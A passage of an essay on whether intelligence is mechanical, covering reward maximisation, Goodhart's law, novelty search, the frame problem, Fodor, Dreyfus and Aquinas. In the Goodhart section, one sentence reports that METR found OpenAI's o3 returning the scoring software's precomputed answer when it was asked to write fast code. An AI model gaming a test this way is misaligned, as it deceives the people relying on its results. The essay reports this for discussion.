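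Even a perfectly resource-rational mind could improve if thinking took fewer resources. If the woman kept a list of things her friend had mentioned wanting, and each idea then took only half a point off her total, her best standard would rise to 90 and she would end up with 90 points instead of 80.

### Intelligence as the pursuit of reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of its examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To do that well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Perception, memory and social skill would then all develop because they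 help to maximise one simple reward. Silver and colleagues thus use reward to explain why intelligence exists, whereas Legg and Hutter had used it to measure intelligence.

Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that its supporting examples are only consistent with it. He has a point, because any behaviour maximises some reward. A squirrel that sits on a branch all day maximises a reward that gives one point for sitting on branches. The hypothesis is substantial only when someone specifies the reward in advance and the reward is much simpler than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Hunger is a reasonable candidate for such a reward.

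In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues argue that an intelligent creature has to balance conflicting aims, so its reward should be a list with one number for each aim instead of a single number. Suppose a robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for each. If its reward is a weighted average of the two scores, it will never choose the compromise, because the compromise always gets 4 and one of the extremes always gets at least 5. But a single number can favour the compromise if the scores are multiplied, which gives 16 for the compromise and 0 for each extreme. The case for separate numbers is stronger when priorities change, because a robot that has learned only from the combined number can't tell how much of it came from safety.

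A related question is whether a reward can express every goal. The reward usually depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed this way. For example, suppose a robot repeatedly drives down street A and then street B, and should keep to the same side on both, but either side is fine. The reward for each side of each street can be any number.

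- The two good policies are left–left and right–right. Together they collect all four rewards.
- The two bad policies are left–right and right–left. Together they also collect all four.
- The good pair and the bad pair therefore have the same total, so both good policies can't beat both bad ones.

Rewarding the robot for staying on the side it used last would solve this, but then the reward depends on the robot's past. So the result limits rewards that ignore the past more than it limits the general idea of optimisation.

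The reward hypothesis, which is older than *Reward is enough*, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) work out what a person's goals would have to be like for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it. One condition is that any two outcomes must be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this excludes goals whose values have no common scale. For example, someone may think that neither a career in medicine nor one in music is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the doctor should make medicine the better choice. Usually it doesn't, which suggests that the person isn't comparing the careers on a single numerical scale.

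This is a good reason to doubt that human goals fit on one scale, but it doesn't show that pursuing a reward can't produce intelligence. Glukhov goes further in *Reward is not enough* (2022) and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence. That now looks too strong. Models like Claude learned first by reducing their errors in predicting text and then partly by increasing a reward. They can now contribute original ideas to mathematics, so optimisation can clearly produce a great deal of intelligence.

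Even if optimisation produces intelligence, intelligence may not itself be optimisation. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but a person doing a crossword isn't trying to have children. Similarly, a training process can maximise a reward and produce a system that pursues something else, or nothing in particular.

### Making one step faster

In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little a whole job may gain from a faster part. If one step takes a fraction *p* of the total time, and someone makes it *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

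1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing a report takes ten hours, four of which are spent reading. A tool that makes the reading ten times faster cuts those four hours to 24 minutes. The report then takes 6.4 hours, so the whole job is 10/6.4 = 1.56 times as fast. Even if the reading took no time, the other six hours would remain, and the job would be only 1.67 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one step leaves the others unchanged, so it may overestimate the gain when the work is thinking. Someone who reads slowly may be working out what to write at the same time, and if a summary replaces the reading, the writing may take eight hours instead of six. The whole job is then only 1.19 times as fast. Timing the steps also counts a break as lost time, though people sometimes do better after one.

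Scientific research can run into the same limit when AI speeds up only the early stages. A laboratory that has ten ideas a month and can test eight falls behind by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests eight and falls behind by twelve. The extra ideas help only if the scientists can tell which eight are the most promising, and that takes judgement or more checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that experimental testing remains slow and expensive.

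Mathematics is partly an exception, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean. But thinking of a drug faster doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

### When the measure becomes the target

Making thinking more efficient also requires a measure of success, and pursuing the measure can spoil it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Keith Hoskin later reworded this and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The usual version now is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

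David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Suppose a school wants children to understand books and gives prizes for the number of pages they read.

- *Regressional:* the page count is an imperfect guide, so the winners will include some children who just had a wet weekend. They will understand less, on average, than their totals suggest.
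- *Extremal:* children who read 100 pages a week may understand more than those who read 20, but a child who gets through 2,000 is probably skimming.
- *Causal:* switching to books with larger print raises the page count without affecting what anyone understands.
- *Adversarial:* a child who wants the prize turns the pages without reading them.

The regressional problem is the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The tallest people won't be the best players, but they will probably be better than people picked at random. If half the variation in a test's scores comes from ability and half from luck, people who score 20 points above average will typically be about 10 points above average in ability, and an examiner who knows this can allow for it.

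The other problems are harder to correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the causal problem could affect a program that learns to score a chatbot's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the program may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score will produce longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, the AI models of its time were too weak to cheat deliberately. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write fast code, had instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed.

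Measures can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the law's force depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. If huge errors are rare enough, choosing the highest scores still tends to choose good results. If they are more common, the very highest scores come mostly from errors, and pushing the score higher becomes useless (the paper's "weak" version of the law) or harmful (its "strong" version). A measure that would mislead someone who maximised it may therefore work well for someone who optimises it gently.

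### Searching without the goal

A measure can mislead even when it is accurate. Someone with two fingers stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together to get them out, although pulling them apart seems more like progress. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this problem with simulated robots in mazes that had dead ends close to the exit.

Each robot had a small neural network that steered it, sensors for nearby walls, and a kind of compass that gave the direction of the exit. A program gave every robot the same fixed time in the maze, bred new robots from those with high scores, and made small random changes to their networks. It went on until a robot reached the exit or it had tried 250,000 of them. In one version, a robot's score depended on how close to the exit it finished. In the other, called novelty search, the score was

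ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here *x* is the place where the robot finished, and the *μ*'s are the *k* nearest places where other robots had finished, including earlier robots in an archive. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and used squared distances. A robot scored well for finishing where few others had, and the exit had no effect on the score. As a control, a third version bred from robots chosen at random.

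| Maze | Novelty search | Goal search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harder | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the easier maze, goal search needed about three times as many attempts on average as novelty search. In the harder one, it did no better than choosing at random. A robot on the right path first had to move away from the exit, which lowered its score, so goal search kept breeding from robots stuck in dead ends. Novelty search soon stopped favouring robots that reached the dead ends because so many had already been there.

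Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to mislead goal search, but in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) they report that novelty search also did better across 360 randomly generated mazes. They also found that no method was reliable once the shortest route was longer than about 80 steps. In the hardest maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and goal search in none. Researchers still use such mazes as a standard test, for example in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026).

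Lehman and Stanley also describe Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by picking the variations they like. Users have produced recognisable cars and butterflies, usually from pictures that looked like something else. Those who set out to breed a particular thing often failed. When researchers set the finished pictures as targets, the same software couldn't effectively reproduce them. Picbreeder is closer to human creativity than a robot in a maze is, but the software may have failed only because similarity to the target was a poor way to choose which pictures to breed.

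An obvious reply is that novelty is itself an objective function. The program scores each robot and breeds from the highest scorers, just as goal search does. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective normally describes where a search should end up, while novelty favours no particular place and keeps changing, since a corner that scores well now will score badly once more robots have finished there. That difference is real, but it lies in what the program optimises. Lehman and Stanley themselves write in their first paper that novelty search explicitly maximises novelty. The experiments are strong evidence against judging every step by how near it seems to the goal, but they are not evidence against optimisation in general. Silver and colleagues could accept all the results and add a reward for doing something new.

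Lehman and Stanley also had to decide which differences counted in novelty search. They treated two robots as different if they finished in different places, however they got there. When they counted only differences in distance from the exit, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. In another experiment they removed two of the outer walls, and novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal search in 2. A robot could now keep scoring well by stopping somewhere new in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

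## Knowing what is relevant, and judgement

Before running novelty search, Lehman and Stanley had to decide that a robot's final position mattered and how it got there didn't. People make choices like this all day, mostly without noticing. The relevance problem is how anyone can find what matters in a situation without first checking everything that might. Several critics of the mechanical view think a step-by-step process can't do this.

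### A robot takes a cup from a cupboard

The problem started as a technical nuisance. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic, so that a machine could work out by deduction what would happen if it did something. They ran into what they called the frame problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains partly through a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. Suppose the robot has these facts in its database:

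- The cup is in the cupboard.
- The spoon is in the cupboard (it is resting in the cup).
- The teapot is blue.
- The room is at 20 degrees.

The robot also has one rule, that whatever it takes ends up in its hand. When it takes the cup, it can deduce that the cup is in its hand, but not that the teapot is still blue, because the rule doesn't exclude the possibility that taking the cup changes the teapot's colour. It needs a second rule that taking things doesn't change colours, a third for temperatures, and so on. A robot with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact would need nearly 100,000 of these extra rules, because most actions leave most facts unchanged.

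It would be simpler to have one general rule that everything stays the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. But in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, and this rule has to give way whenever someone thinks of an exception, such as dropping the cup into a pot of paint. Logicians eventually found several ways round the difficulty. Raymond Reiter's, from 1991, has a single rule for each kind of fact:

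F is true after action *a* ⟺ *a* makes F true, or F was already true and *a* doesn't make it false

The teapot now stays blue, because taking a cup isn't on the list of actions that change colours. The Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved. But the designer still has to list everything that could change each fact. Suppose the list for the spoon's position includes only picking up the spoon. If the robot takes a cup from the cupboard with the spoon inside it, its record will still place the spoon in the cupboard.

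Philosophers took over the name for the wider question of how the robot could know that it had revised every belief that needed revising, without going through its whole database each time it moved an arm. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, fairly calls the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem, but the wider question is the one that matters for intelligence. Telling the robot to consider only relevant facts doesn't help, because relevance depends on the job. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear.

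### Any belief may matter to any other

Fodor was a leading defender of computationalism, but in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that it probably fails for reasoning, which he had always considered non-modular.

Fodor started from the fact that any belief may bear on any other. A detective investigating a burglary, for example, may need to know the time of high tide. Fodor added that a belief's worth depends on everything else a person believes. The news that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates the plans of someone who meant to sail to Chicago, but not of someone who meant to drive. In Fodor's own model of thinking, rules respond only to a sentence's form, which is the same for both people, so the rules can't account for this difference.

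Local steps can still produce a result that depends on all of the input. The total of a ledger depends on every entry, and a clerk finds it by adding one entry at a time. Fodor knew this, but argued that the mind would have to go through all its beliefs for every inference, which would take too long. For some kinds of checking he is clearly right. Suppose someone's beliefs are built out of 100 simple statements, and a machine checks whether they are consistent by trying every combination of true and false. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

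So the argument is about speed, and it works only if there is no good shortcut. People seem to take shortcuts, since they often miss things that follow from what they already know. Fodor replied that a shortcut needs some way to tell what to leave out, which is the original problem again. His reply is good against attempts to write the shortcut down, but weaker if a machine can learn one.

Tell a current language model that Anna put a spoon in a cup and carried the cup to the garden, and it will say that the spoon is in the garden. Nobody gave it a rule about spoons. Part of what it does instead is called attention. For each word, the model calculates a score *s* against every earlier word, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

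weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If "spoon" in the question scores 3 against "cup", 1 against "garden" and 0 against "Anna" (the numbers are invented), the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model mixes in information from those words in those proportions. It repeats this in each layer, so information from "cup" in one layer can lead it to give "garden" more weight in the next. Training sets the numbers that produce the scores.

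Within a text, then, the model does check everything. A thousand words need about half a million comparisons each time, which a modern chip can do very quickly. The model's general knowledge is spread across its stored numbers, and the simplest designs use all of them to produce every word. This is close to what Fodor thought no computing mind would have time to do.

His argument therefore doesn't establish a limit on what machines can do, at least for everyday relevance. It may still be right about people, if the claim is only that they don't reason by applying formal rules to a long list of sentences. But people could reason mechanically in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes in the brain work at the same time, each judging what is relevant to its own speciality, and that a shared workspace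 combines their contributions. Such a process would be mechanical, but it would have no central step for deciding what is relevant that anyone could isolate.

### The four assumptions Dreyfus attacked

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related argument since the 1960s. If a program determines what is relevant by first identifying the context, it has to recognise that context from its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. He called this "a regress of contexts". In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that AI researchers overlooked such problems because they took four assumptions for granted. Later systems have treated these assumptions very differently.

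- *Biological:* the brain processes information with something like on-off switches. AI has not tested this. The units in today's networks mostly produce graded numbers, and the networks would work equally well if the brain were nothing like them.
- *Psychological:* the mind applies formal rules to separate pieces of information, as Newell and Simon's programs did. A language model follows exact rules for multiplying numbers, but above that level nobody gave it rules for holding a conversation. So builders of AI turned out not to need the assumption, and whether it is true of people is as open as before.
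- *Epistemological:* formal rules can capture whatever people do skilfully, well enough for a machine to reproduce it. From 1984 Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had people enter common-sense facts and rules by hand, eventually millions of them, without getting general common sense. But a trained network is a finite set of numbers and exact operations, and it reproduces a great deal of skill. The assumption did badly for rules that people can state and much better for rules that nobody can read.
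- *Ontological:* the world consists of separate facts that mean the same in every situation. Language models do without this as well. Their input comes in separate pieces, but the numbers that represent "cup" in "tea-cup" soon differ from those in "World Cup", because attention mixes in the surrounding words.

Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour applies to much of this. Dreyfus had strong reasons to doubt that skill consists of following rules of conduct, but neural networks work by something more like laws of behaviour.

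Dreyfus also doubted neural networks. In a 1992 edition of the book, he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had needs, desires and a body like theirs. That looks wrong now, because language models learned mostly from text and generalise well enough for people to use them as colleagues.

His followers could once say that AI had succeeded only in narrow settings like chess, where the designer knows in advance what might matter. The games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to discover what matters. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, as R&D World reports. GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9 per cent, and on that run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed. The test's makers had expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's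 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this did not hold.

A small grid game is still a tidy setting, and the model had help from OpenAI software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Ordinary programming is messier. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and much of that work is finding the few files that matter among thousands. So a machine can do much of the work of picking out what is relevant without having a body, however people do it.

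### Whether coping requires a forecast

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a more mathematical objection. They point out that many natural systems are impossible to predict accurately, partly because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. This can happen quickly even under a simple rule, such as repeatedly replacing a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If two starting values differ by a millionth, the gap roughly doubles at each step on average, so after about twenty steps the two numbers are unrelated.

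Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sets out what he calls their coping argument.

1. Some complex systems are impossible to model on a computer accurately enough to rely on.
2. People cope.
3. If the brain is a computer, people can cope only by modelling some of these systems accurately, namely the ones around them.
4. So the brain is not a computer.

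Jonathan Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument and objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models would do, the second premise is false, because floods and stock-market crashes regularly surprise people. If it means anything less, the third premise is false, because computing can be useful without accurate forecasts. A sailor can't predict each gust but can sense the boat leaning and correct for it, and so can a computerised autopilot.

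This reply seems decisive. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that people cope by staying in continuous contact with their surroundings, much as Watt's governor stays in contact with the engine. That may be true of people, but an autopilot that computes also stays in contact with its boat, so such contact doesn't rule out computation.

They also argue that the brain is one of these unpredictable systems, so nobody can copy it accurately on a computer, and therefore it isn't a computer. Jonathan Simon distinguishes copying a particular brain from producing a brain of the same kind. A simulation can fail at the first and still manage the second, as with Turing's imitation of the differential analyser. Failing to match someone thought for thought wouldn't show that the original brain doesn't compute.

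### A proof that learning is too hard

Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a theorem, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer with perfect data about how people behave, and any learning method she likes. In reasonable time she has to produce a program *A*, of limited size, that does slightly better than chance at behaving like a person:

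Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

*s* is a situation, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains those that a person might show in that situation. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a remark are humanlike, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε. "Reasonable" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that a method that could always do this would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

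Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It assumes that the pairs of situations and behaviours could follow almost any pattern, including ones as hard to learn as a good cipher, but human behaviour is one particular pattern with a lot of regularity. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would need to define "humanlike" exactly and account for real learning systems being better at some patterns than others.

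The objection about patterns is strong. Computer scientists know no fast method for solving every puzzle like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT when the number base can be arbitrarily large, yet people can solve this particular one. A theorem about how difficulty grows with size also can't rule out success at any particular size, and language models do far better than chance at producing humanlike replies.

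Van Rooij and colleagues don't deny that the mind may be a kind of computation. They wrote partly to warn cognitive scientists against treating AI systems as models of people just because they behave alike. That warning doesn't depend on the theorem. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 correctly without using the method people are taught, which is to carry the 1.

### Whether relevance requires being alive

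In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm works only in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem and what counts towards solving it. Living things inhabit a large world, where they have to turn a vague situation into a defined problem before they can solve it. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization. They think organisms can do it because an organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, which makes some things matter to it. They also argue that the process can't be an algorithm.

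The theory of relevance realization is older than this claim, and John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, helped develop it. Computer scientists have since used the theory to design a program called R3CON, described in *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026). The program answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. In one example, the question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and the documents are the letters, diaries and cuttings that make up Bram Stoker's novel.

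A newspaper cutting in the novel *Dracula* reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship. On its own, the cutting tells the reader little about Dracula. R3CON reads the documents in two rounds. It first summarises what each one contributes to the question, then rereads each one alongside the summaries of all the others. In the last entry in the ship's log, the captain writes that he means to tie his hands to the wheel, so in the second round R3CON can identify the corpse as the captain and count him as a victim. R3CON found all 13 victims, while all nine rival systems missed at least the deaths on the ship. On two standard tests, it scored about 20 and 8 percentage points higher than the best rival.

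The underlying model had very likely been trained on *Dracula*, but most of the rivals ran on the same model and failed. A program read everything twice and so handled just the kind of case Fodor had in mind, where a document that seems to have little to do with the question becomes relevant because of another document.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that Theologitis and colleagues supplied the question, so the program started in a small world. That is true, but they would then be claiming only that the goal isn't the machine's own, and no longer that a machine can't find what is relevant to a goal. Whether a goal is a machine's own may also be a matter of degree. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, draw on the same work by Jaeger and colleagues and agree that an organism's purposes come from maintaining itself, whereas a designer or user gives a hammer its purpose.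 But they treat this as one sign of agency among several, and deny that it can separate every organism from every possible machine.

### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He held that deciding is calculation, which a machine can do, but that choosing takes judgement. McCarthy had asked what judges know that people can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum's main reply was that it doesn't matter, because computers ought not to do some jobs even if they can. This is a claim about who should have authority over people's lives, so no later machine could refute it, and it isn't evidence that judgement is anything other than mechanical.

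In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation, however impressive. Judgement requires a thinker to know that its picture of the world is not the world itself, to revise that picture when it doesn't match the world, and to care about getting it right.

Part of this is testable. In his newsletter, Jack Clark describes an experiment in which AI agents had to find the thermal properties of an unknown material. They had a heat-flow simulator, the results of one real heating experiment, and a budget for four more. Nobody told them that the simulator might be wrong, for instance because it left out a glued joint in the real sample. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their normal settings. Those two can evidently trust measurements over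 a model that conflicts with them. Whether they care about the truth is a different question, close to the one about consciousness, and we can't answer it from their reports on the sample.

Judgement about what is worth doing is harder to test, since there is often no agreed right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score the proposals again. At first the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of those choices. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60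 per cent, and the others were too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing.

Some of the mistakes were about relevance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points, though the order is obviously irrelevant. Each proposal was also a response to a question, and models focused on how well it answered that question despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

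Being good at other work doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance here. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar gap in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Mowshowitz rates its intelligence as very high and its wisdom as very low. Epoch AI found similar evidence when it tried models on its own staff's work, and none met the employee standard.

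The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little room to think and couldn't search the web. The test also judges models against the researchers' opinions, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right.

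*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided that last difficulty by scoring results. It gave models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI research. Each chose which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI model wrote all the code so that programming skill couldn't affect the comparison. The study measured the computing time each needed to reach a given result, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient by this measure, as if it needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the experts got in 40. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead probably isn't luck, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic also reports that AI agents looking for ways to reduce deception in a model found a method that beat experienced researchers' ideas.

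Deciding which experiment to run next surely takes judgement, so it is no longer plausible that machines can only calculate. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems where an experiment soon shows whether an idea was any good, so a model can correct a poor choice. Someone choosing between research proposals may wait years to learn whether they chose well. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave everyone the problem, so their result doesn't show whether a model can find one worth solving.

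## What philosophers have meant by contemplation

Unlike choosing a problem or solving it, contemplation does not aim at a result. Carr thought Google had little room for it. Philosophers who value contemplation have claimed that it has no further goal, that it takes in wholes at once, that it is receptive, and that it changes what a person cares about. These claims are relevant to different parts of the mechanical view.

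### Activity for its own sake

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that contemplation (*theoria*) is the highest happiness open to human beings. He says people can keep it up longer than any other activity. A just person needs other people to treat justly, but a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues. Contemplation also produces nothing beyond itself, so people must love it for its own sake, whereas they work to have leisure and fight wars to have peace.

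Aristotle used "contemplation" to mean thinking about something one already understands, rather than trying to work it out. He thought that people who have knowledge spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it. A mathematician who goes on thinking about a proof after understanding it is closer to his ideal than one who is still searching for a proof.

If contemplation has no result, it can't be optimised by reaching the same result faster. Taylor could speed up a machinist because a steel part is the same whether it takes ten minutes or five to make, but someone who looks at a painting for five minutes instead of ten hasn't done the same looking in half the time. Aristotle says that wiser people contemplate better, though, so even on his account contemplation can be improved, and it need not contradict the claim that intelligence is optimisable.

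Whether an activity has a further goal also seems to concern why it is worth doing, not how it works. A woman running for pleasure uses the same muscles as a woman running for a bus. An admirer of contemplation can reply that a goal often determines what people ignore and when they stop. Someone looking up a train ignores the others in the timetable and stops when she finds hers. Someone thinking about a dead friend has no such rule, and can't say in advance which memories matter. The reply is fair, but it shows only that contemplation may be a different process from looking things up. That process could still be mechanical. Watt's governor, for example, is mechanical even though its task has no end point.

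### Movement and rest

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas explained contemplation using an older distinction between *ratio*, or reason, and *intellectus*, or understanding. In *Whether the reason is distinct from the intellect?*, an article in his *Summa Theologica*, he writes that to understand is simply to grasp a truth, while to reason is to go from one thing understood to another. He compares understanding and reasoning to rest and movement, or to having something and getting it. Angels, he thought, grasp truths without reasoning, but people mostly have to reach them in steps. He didn't think people have two separate powers for this, because the same thing that moves towards a place also comes to rest there.

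*Thomas Aquinas and Contemplative Acts* (Gorman, 2025) gives an example. Someone who knows that all dogs are mammals and that all mammals are warm-blooded can reason that all dogs are warm-blooded. Once she simply holds that conclusion in mind, she is using *intellectus*.

In the *Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas asks whether the contemplative life consists of one act or many. He answers that many acts lead up to contemplation, including accepting starting points and drawing conclusions from them, but that only the last act, gazing on the truth, is contemplation. In his view, reasoning has to stop before contemplation can begin, and contemplation at its most intense doesn't last long.

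The German philosopher Josef Pieper (1952) revived the distinction in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture*. He wrote that truth offers itself to *intellectus* "like a landscape to the eye", and that some of this effortless awareness accompanies all reasoning. He thought a society organised entirely around work would have no room for philosophy, because philosophy can't serve any end but its own. He was arguing partly against Immanuel Kant. According to the Kirk Center's *An essay on Josef Pieper's "Leisure"*, Kant held that people gain knowledge only through active effort, such as comparing and distinguishing, and regarded the Romantics as frauds because they "did no work".

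If people can grasp a truth without going through steps, that part of intelligence isn't discrete, and an investigator has no steps to separate. But Aquinas's account of human thinking partly resembles the mechanical view. His thinker goes through a series of steps and then rests in the result, much as the machine that adds 1 goes through its steps and stops with the answer on the strip. The main difference is that the machine does nothing after it stops, whereas Aquinas considered contemplation an activity.

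Gorman proposes that the thought "all men are mortal" is contemplative when someone rests in it, and not when they use it as a step towards another conclusion. He admits that this goes beyond anything Aquinas explicitly says. Rik Van Nieuwenhove had cautiously suggested that contemplation might be a fourth kind of mental act, in addition to grasping a concept, making a judgement and reasoning, but Gorman finds no good support for this in the texts. If his own proposal is right, contemplation needs no mechanism of its own, because the same thought can be contemplative on one occasion and not on another.

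Gorman also explains that, for Aquinas, people can have only one thought at a time, but that thought can have parts and cover several things. "Horses are warm-blooded" is one thought about two things, and someone could even think of the whole order of nature, from stones to angels, in one thought. So a whole grasped at once can still have parts, and psychologists could study how a mind puts them together.

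### Steps that the thinker doesn't notice

Perhaps grasping something at once is just fast processing whose steps the thinker can't observe. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 document comparing artificial and human intelligence, suggests in a footnote that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* echoes parts of the medieval distinction. Kahneman's fast thinking includes recognising anger in a face, where people are aware of the result but not of how they reached it.

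Some experiments support this explanation. People who see a floating square in Julesz's random-dot pictures don't notice their brains comparing the two images, and each extra digit delayed Sternberg's students too briefly for anyone to feel. Even Pieper's landscape is a poor example of seeing everything at once. The eye sees fine detail only in a small area near the centre of its view, so people take in a landscape by moving their eyes several times a second, though they seem to see it all at once.

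People's reports of how thinking feels are therefore weak evidence that thinking has no steps. They aren't good evidence that it has steps either, since people can explain a decision by describing reasoning they never did.

The best argument for *intellectus* comes from Aquinas and doesn't depend on how anything feels. He argued that reasoning must start from something the thinker already understands without reasoning. In 1895, Lewis Carroll illustrated a related difficulty with a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The version below replaces his geometry example with one about dogs.

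1. The tortoise accepts that all dogs are mammals and that all mammals are warm-blooded, but not that all dogs are warm-blooded.
2. Achilles asks it to accept a rule: if both statements are true, then all dogs are warm-blooded.
3. The tortoise accepts the rule, but still doesn't accept the conclusion.
4. Achilles offers another rule, that if the two statements and the first rule are true, then all dogs are warm-blooded.
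5. The tortoise accepts that too, and the argument can go on for ever.

So at some point a thinker has to see that a conclusion follows, without needing yet another rule.

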